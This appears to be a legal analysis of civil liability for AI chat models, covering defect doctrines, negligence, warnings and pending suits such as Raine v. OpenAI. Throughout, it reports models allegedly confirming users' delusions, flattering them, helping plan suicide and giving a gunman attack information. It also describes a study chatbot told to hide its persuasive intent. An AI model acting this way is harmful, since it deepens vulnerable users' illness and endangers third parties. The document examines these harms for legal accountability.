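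The plaintiff's main difficulty is showing that such incidents ordinarily result from a defect. Jurors know from experience that sound car seats don't collapse at red lights, but they don't know how often a well-made chat model confirms a user's delusion. The provider will produce evidence that every model sometimes does. That evidence weakens the inference that this model was defective, though it doesn't settle the matter, because a whole industry can sell defective products.

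She is better able to rule out other causes. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on a refrigerator, while the defendants blamed the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to trial because the family had expert evidence against the stove theory. A chat log usually makes this easier because it shows, for instance, whether the woman asked the model to play a part in a story or pressed it for hours until it agreed with her. If another company built the app, she also needs that company's system prompt.

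Rerunning the snapshot shows how often the model fails, but not why. The provider may object that the plaintiff shouldn't rely on an inference when the snapshot still exists and anyone can test it, but she should still be able to, because the doctrine exists for cases in which the plaintiff can't find the cause.

### Treating a stray reply as a manufacturing defect

Copies of a model's weights are normally identical, but a plaintiff can look for a manufacturing defect by comparing the model's replies instead. A bottling plant that produces one fractured bottle in 500 doesn't choose which customer gets it. Similarly, because a chat model picks its words partly at random, it might give 499 users a safe reply and one user a dangerous reply. On this theory, the provider's instructions are the intended design, and the dangerous reply departs from it.

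Dickinson supports a similar result for AI systems generally. He imagines a self-driving truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its neural network mistook stopped cars for background scenery. Investigators can trace the error only to the weights. He thinks courts could apply the kind of strict liability they already use for manufacturing defects.

Ramakrishnan thinks the manufacturing label probably doesn't fit, because a tendency in the weights affects the whole product line rather than a single unit. If a court wants strict liability for a model's egregious behavior, he thinks "strict liability for a design defect" would be a more accurate name. He has the better argument about the label. A fractured bottle differs physically from the others in its crate, but the woman used the same model as everyone else and was exposed to the same risk. Still, the reasons courts gave for making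 bottlers pay without proof of carelessness also apply to her case.

### Penalizing the makers who try to prevent harm

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raised a different objection in July 2026. He argues that the Restatement (Third) defines both manufacturing defects and malfunctions as departures from what the maker evidently intended. This definition suits an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical conditions. If it inflates correctly and a passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned. But AI developers usually describe a safety measure by the harm it should prevent, as in "do not crash" or "filter harmful content." Any such harm then departs from the developer's intent, even if the developer was careful and the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

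In the woman's case, the provider told its model never to confirm delusions, so the reply departs from the provider's intent and the provider is strictly liable. A competitor that gave no such instruction could have a model that confirms delusions ten times as often, yet its replies wouldn't depart from any stated intent. Someone injured by that model would have to prove a design defect or negligence instead. Lawyers for either company would therefore have a reason to recommend fewer safety instructions.

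This is a strong objection to treating every safety goal as a specification. It would be weaker if the provider had stated a measurable limit, for example that the model should confirm a delusion in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. A version that did so in one conversation in 500 would then fall short of its specification, much as a badly made airbag does. But if courts treated such limits as binding, providers would have a reason not to write them down.

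Geistfeld would return to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. Building on work by law professor Michael Green, he argues that the section rested on a kind of warranty in tort law that covered products that malfunctioned in ways consumers didn't expect. A court would ask whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected, not whether it fell short of the developer's goal. If consumers have been adequately warned about a danger the maker can't remove, they don't expect perfect safety, so a single failure would not automatically be a malfunction.

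Under this rule, the woman's claim depends heavily on the warning. A line below the text box saying that the model makes mistakes might prepare a user for a wrong date, but not for a model that agrees her brother is an impostor. If that was the only notice, she has a good claim. If the provider had specifically warned that the model sometimes confirms delusions, it could argue that consumers expected occasional failures. She might then lose even if her illness kept her from understanding the warning, because the rule depends on what ordinary consumers expect. The rule also treats a provider that tested its model thoroughly much like one that barely tested it, if both gave the same warning. The woman would need a negligence claim to argue that the provider tested too little.

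### Negligence with a malfunction rule of its own

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because product law focuses jurors on the finished product rather than on how the company tested and monitored it. The woman's real complaint may be that the provider tested too little and so never discovered the tendency. California's risk-benefit instruction would have jurors consider an "alternative design," which he thinks would confuse them or lead them to the testing only indirectly. The negligence instruction would instead have them consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

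Monitoring raises the same problem. Suppose the provider's software flagged the woman's conversation but an employee failed to review it. The employee's mistake wouldn't be a defect in the model. How much human review is reasonable also depends on how well the software flags conversations, and jurors in a negligence case can weigh the two together.

A plaintiff can usually bring both a product claim and a negligence claim, but Ramakrishnan worries that the product claim will distort the negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing the Blazer if the design was not defective. The decision concerned negligent design, so a plaintiff could argue that it doesn't cover careless monitoring. But jurors would hear all the evidence in one trial and might not keep the two claims separate.

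Negligence has its own serious disadvantage, the cost of proving carelessness. The woman needs the provider's internal records and an expert who can interpret them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent evaluators used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models. Some may not want to testify against those companies.

Ramakrishnan's solution is to add a malfunction rule to negligence law. It would extend *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident that occurred. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. Under the proposed rule, a plaintiff who proved that a model had malfunctioned could take her case to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version,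 the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

Courts could leave "malfunction" undefined at first, as they once did with "defect," or they could define it as behavior that does one of the following:

- It would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- It violates a clear safety expectation that users or other people hold.
- It contradicts the developer's own specific intentions, or intentions that the developer was careless not to have.

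The woman could rely on either of the last two definitions. Under the third, a provider would gain little by omitting a safety instruction, because the definition also covers intentions the developer should have had. This limits the force of Geistfeld's objection to using the developer's intentions. A failure also does less damage to the provider's case, because the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to. The provider can respond with its records, including how many simulated conversations with deluded users it ran, how often the model failed, and what staff did about the failures.

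If those records show that the provider took every reasonable precaution, the woman should lose. Ramakrishnan accepts this partly because he fears that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing widely useful models.

Negligence law may also offer no remedy when nobody is physically harmed, because developers generally have no duty to avoid causing purely emotional harm. If the reply had terrified the woman for a month without causing an injury, she might have no claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to cases in which a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing or violates clear safety expectations.

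### Training choices and review before release

Even if nobody chose a model's weights, its developer chose how to train and test it. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) answered an earlier version of the objection that product law overlooks how developers work. She argued that a plaintiff can support a product claim with evidence of the developer's choices, including how it configured the training program, cleaned the data and tested the model. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks product law will sometimes distort the significance of that evidence.

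Sharkey's approach could help the woman if her expert looked for a different way to train the model instead of a different prompt. The expert might fine-tune the snapshot on several thousand conversations in which a user believes that relatives are impostors, and then repeat the reruns. If the failure rate fell from one in 500 to one in 50,000 and the model still performed well on ordinary tasks, she would have a reasonable alternative design and wouldn't have to explain which weights caused the original reply.

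Testing is harder to fit into a product claim because a provider can double the length of its tests without changing the model. Poor testing helps prove a design defect only if better tests would have led the provider to train the model differently, add a safeguard or delay the release. Ramakrishnan's criticism is strongest here, because a negligence claim can directly address the decision to release a poorly tested model.

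Sharkey wants courts and regulators to handle these risks together, as they do with drugs. A drug manufacturer runs three phases of clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results before the drug goes on sale. Some dangers still appear only after a larger and more varied group of people takes it. Sharkey argues that product lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to keep looking for those dangers, and that regulators can use the findings to impose new requirements. For AI systems that keep changing, she would put more emphasis on monitoring after release.

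In the woman's case, a reviewer could have required tests with simulated psychotic users before release and set a maximum failure rate. A court would then have a standard that didn't depend on the provider's own safety goals, which would avoid much of Geistfeld's problem. But a provider may update a chat model every few weeks and sell it for thousands of uses, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. A reviewer would have to decide which updates needed new tests. No American agency reviews general-purpose chat models this way. Sharkey sees lawsuits as a way to produce information until regulators know enough to write good rules.

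Government approval could also limit later lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's design claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved the label. A law creating premarket review for chat models would need to specify whether approval protects the provider from lawsuits.

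### Strict liability without a defect

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would hold AI developers strictly liable even when nobody can show a defect. The closest existing rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where the company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every precaution. Weil argues that negligence fails when a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent. As Ramakrishnan quotes him, in such a case "there is simply no reasonable precaution" that a court can say the developer should have taken. Weil also thinks causation would be hard to prove under negligence.

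Weil's argument draws on a familiar point in the economics of law. Suppose a truck driver takes a much longer route to the store because the scenery is better. He drives carefully, but the extra distance exposes more pedestrians to danger. Courts in negligence cases examine how he drove, and rarely ask whether the trip was worth the risk. If he had to pay for every injury he caused, he would have to consider that himself. Weil believes AI developers should likewise bear the cost of their decision to release a model.

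Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. AI developers defend themselves by saying that they took reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which one had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. A jury that heard a developer admit it couldn't control its model might well award punitive damages.

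This answers Weil where the risk was large and the developer knew about it. It is less convincing in the woman's case, because the remaining risk was small, the model helped many people, and a jury might reasonably decide that releasing it was not careless. Under Weil's rule she would still recover if she proved that the reply caused her fall. Existing law would probably not let her recover on that proof alone, since the Restatement's rule on abnormally dangerous activities excludes those in common usage, and talking with a chat model is now very common.

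Ramakrishnan also warns that strict liability can give a developer less incentive to take care than negligence does when the possible damage exceeds everything it owns. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets must choose between a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by taking extra care. This concern applies to catastrophes and does not extend to a single injury such as a broken back.

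The table compares how the rules would treat three providers whose models gave the same harmful reply, assuming the reply caused the injury.

| Rule | Gave the instruction and tested thoroughly | Gave the instruction but barely tested | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction doctrine in product law | Jury may infer a defect | Jury may infer a defect | Jury may infer a defect |
| Manufacturing defect, with the instruction as the specification | Liable | Liable | Not liable on this theory |
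| Consumer expectations after a warning | Depends on the warning | Depends on the warning | Depends on the warning |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | Has a good defense | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Strict liability without a defect | Liable | Liable | Liable |

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for risks

Sharkey expects lawsuits to produce information about risks, but Ramakrishnan warns that they can also discourage developers from looking for those risks. A test that reveals a danger can help a plaintiff prove what caused her injury. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Lawsuits can have both effects, because they can force a company to disclose its existing records while giving it a reason to create fewer.

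According to Ramakrishnan, strict liability wouldn't remove the problem, because proof that a company knew about a danger could still increase what it pays. It could also make one part of the problem worse. If criminals attack a computer network using a hosted model, the provider's logs may show which model they used, but if they run open weights on their own computers, the victims may never find out. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of being held liable by releasing a dangerous model as open weights, the less controlled option. Under negligence law, that choice could itself count as careless, but strict liability doesn't penalize it.

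A malfunction rule for negligence could reduce the advantage providers gain by not testing. If the woman can reach the jury with only the chat log, a provider that never tested for delusions has no test records to defend itself with. The rule would help less with harms that leave no log and that victims can't trace to a particular model. Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to investigate a harm or to hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants regulators to have the power to require investigation before anyone is hurt.

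### The American Law Institute's project

Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are also the reporters (drafters) of the American Law Institute's Principles project on AI. The institute's project description, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, mentions no approved text that a court could cite.

The American Law Institute's project covers bodily injury and property damage. It leaves out defamation, copyright and privacy, which other Institute projects address, and the Institute says it will consider later whether to cover other kinds of harm. The woman's broken back would be within the project's scope, but a user's delusion that deepened without bodily injury might not be. The project's reporters will have to reconcile or choose between their own approaches. Geistfeld would restore a form of strict product liability based on consumer expectations, while Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence.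 Neither professor's article states the Institute's position.

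## Judging whether users were adequately warned

A failure-to-warn claim is about what the provider told people, so a plaintiff can bring one even if nobody can explain why the model failed or propose a better way to build it. A provider that knows its model sometimes endorses delusions but can't yet prevent this may still have to warn users.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out the claim for jurors in that state. The plaintiff must prove that:

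- the product had a risk that the maker knew about, or could have known about from generally accepted science when it supplied the product;
- the risk was a substantial danger in intended or foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse;
- ordinary consumers would not have recognized it;
- the maker did not warn of it adequately;
- the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm.

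California courts expect a maker to know what an expert in its field would know, so a provider isn't excused because its staff had not read the research. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, found that people who trusted the chatbot more also reported more emotional dependence on it. After March 2025, a provider would struggle to argue that this risk was unknowable, although the trial doesn't show that trust caused the dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

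Proof that a company knew about one danger doesn't prove that it knew about another. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a man killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his estate and hers are suing in separate courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case partly because a warning claim depends on which specific risks the company knew about, and what it knew about self-harm may differ from what it knew about violence toward others.

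A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger. Most users know that chat models get facts wrong, so a provider has a good defense against a claim that it failed to warn them of this. But few users would guess that a model's safeguards can weaken after several hours of conversation.

In California, a seller can be strictly liable for leaving out a feasible warning even if it had a sensible reason to do so. A provider sued for negligence, however, can argue that a careful company would have left the warning out, perhaps because users already saw too many notices. States that follow the Restatement (Third) allow that argument in product claims too, because their test is whether a reasonable warning was missing.

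### General notices and specific warnings

The best-known notice on a chat model is the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A post on Oxford's Uehiro blog questioned whether this warning protects people from their tendency to treat the model as a person. The warning also gives no useful instruction to someone who relies on the model for company.

A specific warning would name the danger and tell the user what to do about it. The wording below is invented.

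| Danger | Possible warning | The provider's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | "Some users come to rely on this companion and withdraw from other people. If you notice this, take a break and talk to someone you trust." | Most users never have this problem |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | "Safety features become less reliable in long chats. Start a new one if you are discussing your health or safety." | Nobody knows the length at which this begins |
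| Reinforcement of delusions | "This model may agree with you when you are wrong. Do not stop taking medication because of anything it writes." | A user in psychosis may not believe the warning |

These objections have some force, but none justifies giving no warning. A harder problem is the number of possible warnings. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that a warning costs so little that leaving one out can look careless, yet too many warnings confuse or desensitize users. A general-purpose model has more hazards than anyone would read about at sign-up. In health care, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, AI output varies, which makes it hard to describe possible failures without overstating the risk or making the tool less useful. A provider can partly address this by putting the most serious dangers first and showing the others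 only when a conversation makes them relevant.

Advertising can also undermine a warning. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the state alleges that the company failed to warn users of dangers while marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children. If the allegation is true, a small warning under the text box would do little to correct the impression left by the marketing.

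### Who should receive the warning

An adult can use a warning at sign-up to decide whether to use the service at all. A child may not be able to make that decision, so the warning may have to reach a parent. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) recounts that in *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the warning claim proceed because Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. A notice inside her son's private conversations would not have reached her. The provider could have warned parents in the app store listing or asked for a parent's email address, and the age rating was also a message to parents.

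A provider that sells access through an API often has no screen where it can show users a warning. California lets a manufacturer rely on the companies it supplies to warn final consumers when it has no effective way to reach them itself. The provider's duty is then mainly to give its business customer enough specific information to warn its own users. A contract can also allocate responsibility. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which HLC discusses, a software license left a clinic responsible for interpreting heart scans, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care in negligence for that interpretation. That reasoning is less persuasive for a companion app, where no doctor reads the output before the user does. A provider could also train its model to give some warnings in its replies, which would reach users through any company's app.

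### Warnings after an update or a discovery

The timing of a warning matters most when a model changes. In the earlier hypothetical case, a man signed up for a companion model on March 1, an update on April 10 made it more agreeable, and on April 20 it endorsed his belief that his medication was poison. No notice on March 1 could have described a tendency that the model acquired in April. If users complained on April 14, the provider had six days to warn him.

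Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) covers this situation. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can get the warning to them in a form they can act on.
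- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

This duty is separate from any duty to recall the product. Not every state accepts section 10, though California courts have described the duty to warn as continuing for as long as a product is in use. They did so in a case about a medical product, and a provider would argue that the rule applies only to such products.

A toaster manufacturer often fails the second and third conditions because it doesn't know who owns its toasters. The provider of a hosted model usually has an account for each user and controls the interface, so it could show all of them a notice within hours, before engineers had finished a rollback. The burden is small, so the fourth condition is easy to meet for any serious danger. The provider's remaining excuse is that a few complaints may not establish that an update caused the problem. A developer of open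 weights has a better excuse because it can't identify most of the people running copies, though it can still post a notice on the download page.

If a court treats an update as a new distribution, the ordinary duty to warn applies again on April 10, so the plaintiff doesn't need section 10.

### Notices required by statute

New York and California now require some notices regardless of what a jury might think of them. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, an operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice at the start is required no more than once a day. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

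Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. All operators must disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. They must also have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

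Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system.

Complying with these laws doesn't settle a failure-to-warn claim. SB 243 expressly leaves other legal duties in place, and courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum. The notices also concern a different danger, since a user can know that a companion is software and still not know that it may encourage a delusion.

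### Whether notices change what users do

Recent experiments suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI has little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, the same banner with a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or a longer version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

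The plain AI label made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. The two specific warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. They did not reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologize or make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, because the margin of error for people's sense of being right extended to about 0.2 standard deviations. It tested one conversation with people who had ordinary quarrels, so it is weaker evidence about users in crisis.

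*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar result for political persuasion. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

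A companion app could make a similar disclosure, for example that its system prompt includes instructions to be affectionate and keep the conversation going. The effect may not carry over from politics to loneliness, and it may not last once users have seen the notice many times. But the result gives courts a reason to ask whether a notice gave users information they lacked.

Reminders might also do harm, though the support for this is mostly argument rather than data. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They point out that people often confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding deepens attachment. Reminding an isolated user that their only source of support isn't a person could make the loneliness worse. In an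 extreme case, they warn, it could encourage thoughts of leaving this world to join the chatbot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that disclosure can deepen trust, and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) suggests that repeated reminders may spoil real support. None of these works tested reminders on distressed users. They give reason to be careful about when a reminder appears, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still think reminders may be useful in some contexts.

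### Whether the user would have followed a warning

The plaintiff has to show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. This is hard to prove because it depends on what the user would have done if warned, and the user may be dead. Some courts therefore apply the heeding presumption, which assumes that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning. The defendant must then produce evidence that the user would have ignored it.

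JD Supra's *50 state heeding presumption survey*, whose latest case dates from 2018, counts 16 states that presume a user would have heeded an adequate warning, some only in limited situations. California and Florida, where so many chatbot suits are pending, do not recognize the presumption, and New York's highest court has indicated that the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff. In New Jersey the presumption applies mainly when the plaintiff can't prove the point directly, such as after a suicide. Nevada's Supreme Court rejected it in a tobacco case because it did not want to encourage reliance on warnings. The Restatement (Third) also omits it, as Hoffman (2017) notes. Geistfeld, in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, criticized a draft of that Restatement for making plaintiffs prove that a warning would have worked, because that requirement undercuts the economic reason for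 holding sellers liable for poor warnings.

A provider would cite the banner experiments to rebut the presumption. The plaintiff can answer that a warning is also meant to let people decide against using a product, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that both specific warnings made people slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again. A parent may also act on a warning that a teenager would ignore. The user's chat log is better evidence than any average result from a study. The provider has a strong argument if the user dismissed four hotline notices and kept typing, but the plaintiff has one if the user once stopped for the night after the model suggested a break.

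### Why a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design

The older Restatement allowed a seller to assume that users would follow an adequate warning, and a product that was safe when used as the warning directed was not defective. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* explains that under the newer Restatement, a warning is only one factor. A maker that could reasonably have designed out a danger can't leave a significant part of it in place and warn about it instead. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had ignored a prominent label warning against mounting a tire on a rim of the wrong size, and the tire exploded. The manufacturer was still liable because a safer tire design was available.

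The experiments strengthen the case for applying this rule to chat models. A banner that lowers users' trust without reducing the model's influence on them is a poor substitute for making the model less sycophantic. A provider that argues in court that its users would have ignored any warning also supports the plaintiff's claim that only a design change would have protected them. Warnings during risky conversations create a similar difficulty, because a provider that can recognize a delusion reliably enough to display a notice can probably use the same signal to change the model's reply. The notice is easier to defend when no reasonable design change would remove the danger, or while engineers are still working on such a change.

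### Warning people who never used the model

A man shot people at Florida State University in April 2025, killing two. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued the company in August.

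Joshi's complaint, which Rinkerman summarizes, contains two ideas of a warning. The first is a product warning to the public about ChatGPT's hazards. Causation is a serious problem for that claim, because it is hard to see what Chabba could have done with such a notice, and it would not have deterred a man planning a massacre. The second is an alert from ChatGPT to a person who could decide whether to call the police. That might have stopped the shooting, but a claim that ChatGPT should have sent such an alert is closer to a design or negligence claim than to one about labels. Joshi brings design and negligence claims too, along with one that OpenAI was careless in letting this man keep his account.

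OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. The company says it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi, responding to another of the company's defenses, argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect its conduct.

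American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless there is a special relationship. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt such a duty for a psychiatrist in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), which helps OpenAI. Joshi can reply that a psychiatrist only listens, while ChatGPT allegedly supplied information for the attack. That allegation fits better under Florida's rule about people who create a foreseeable risk, which Judge Conway relied on in *Garcia*.

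Even then, a court would have to decide what should trigger an alert. The crisis filter in the earlier example raised about 50,000 false alarms a week. Seeing a hotline number would barely inconvenience those users, but reporting them to the police could do real harm. A workable duty would probably require human review and apply only to specific, credible threats. Joshi's case would then depend heavily on what the gunman wrote before the attack and whether OpenAI's systems or staff detected it.

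## Proving that the defect caused the injury: the chatbot lawsuits

A plaintiff can recover damages for a defective design or a missing warning only if it caused her injury. Suppose a kitchen burns down and the owner blames a toaster with a bad switch. She has to prove that the fire started at the toaster and that the switch started it, because a dishcloth left on a toaster with no defect can also catch fire. If her lodger put the dishcloth there on purpose, the manufacturer will argue that the lodger caused the fire.

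Suits over chat models raise the same issues: whether the conversation contributed to the injury, whether a safer model would have had the same effect, and whether the user's own act or someone else's crime breaks the causal link. A fire investigator can look for burn marks, but in these cases much depends on what one person, often now dead, was thinking.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their strict liability claim relies on the consumer expectations test. They also claim negligence and failure to warn. The table compares their main allegations with OpenAI's answer of November 2025, and no jury has evaluated either account.

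| The parents allege | OpenAI answers |
|---|---|
| Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, and within months it was his closest confidant | He had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT |
| The model discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death | The model directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| GPT-4o's memory, human manner and constant agreement made him dependent, and OpenAI rushed its safety tests | OpenAI tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and it passed |
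| OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone | He broke the terms of use, which require a parent's consent for minors and forbid users to seek help with self-harm or get around safeguards |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's position that a "full reading of [Adam's] chat history" clears the company. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether the conversations contributed to his death at all, and the 100 directions to seek help and the safety tests are relevant to whether a defect contributed to it. The terms of use support an argument that Adam's own conduct was to blame.

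Adam died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so evidence about that update can't show what the model did to him. His parents need evidence about the versions he used between the autumn of 2024 and his death.

### The other suits and the latest rulings

Most of the suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 California cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431; *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and motions that the cases share, but each plaintiff still has to prove what caused their own injury. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over, so OpenAI could not challenge the complaints in the meantime.

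The petition for coordination covered eight cases, all about GPT-4o. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, warns that the petition is a partisan account. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and the Focal described that question as still central to the litigation. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), published the same day, reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

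Stein-Erik Soelberg, the man in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His estate is suing in federal court, and hers is suing through its executor, First County Bank, in the coordinated state proceeding. On April 13, 2026, Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case in deference to the state court. He was deciding where the claim could proceed and did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused any harm.

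Other plaintiffs continue to sue OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim over medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists five private suits from two days in October and a group of suits by states. One of the five, *Doe v. OpenAI*, is a proposed class action about the collection of children's data, not about an injury.

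| Case | Court | Injury alleged | Alleged defect | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | San Francisco, coordinated | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Memory, human manner, sycophancy, no action on flagged messages | OpenAI answered in November 2025; coordinated February 2026 |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | Los Angeles and San Francisco, coordinated | Four suicides, at ages 17 to 48; three users with delusions | The same features of GPT-4o; no warning | Coordinated February 2026 |
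| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | San Francisco, coordinated | Killing of Suzanne Adams | Reinforcing her son's paranoia | Coordinated February 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Federal, Northern California | Soelberg's suicide | Sycophancy and memory; no warning | Judge refused to dismiss or pause, April 2026 |
| Stalking suit | San Francisco | Danger from a former boyfriend | Letting him keep using ChatGPT | Judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his logs, April 2026 |
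| Canadian mother's suit | California state court | Daughter's suicide | Encouraging or aiding self-harm | Filed June 2026 |
| Suit by a man with bipolar disorder | San Francisco | Suicide attempt | No safeguard against deepening delusions | Filed July 2026 |
| Florida pastor's suit | California state court | Blockage of the lung arteries after delayed care | Inaccurate medical advice mixed with spiritual guidance | Filed July 2026 |
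| *Habib v. OpenAI* | San Francisco, coordinated | Suicide of a 15-year-old | Steering him into dark philosophy; weak safeguards | Filed October 2026 |
| *Hill* and *Works v. OpenAI* | San Francisco | Psychosis | Emotional manipulation | Filed October 2026; lawyers expect coordination |

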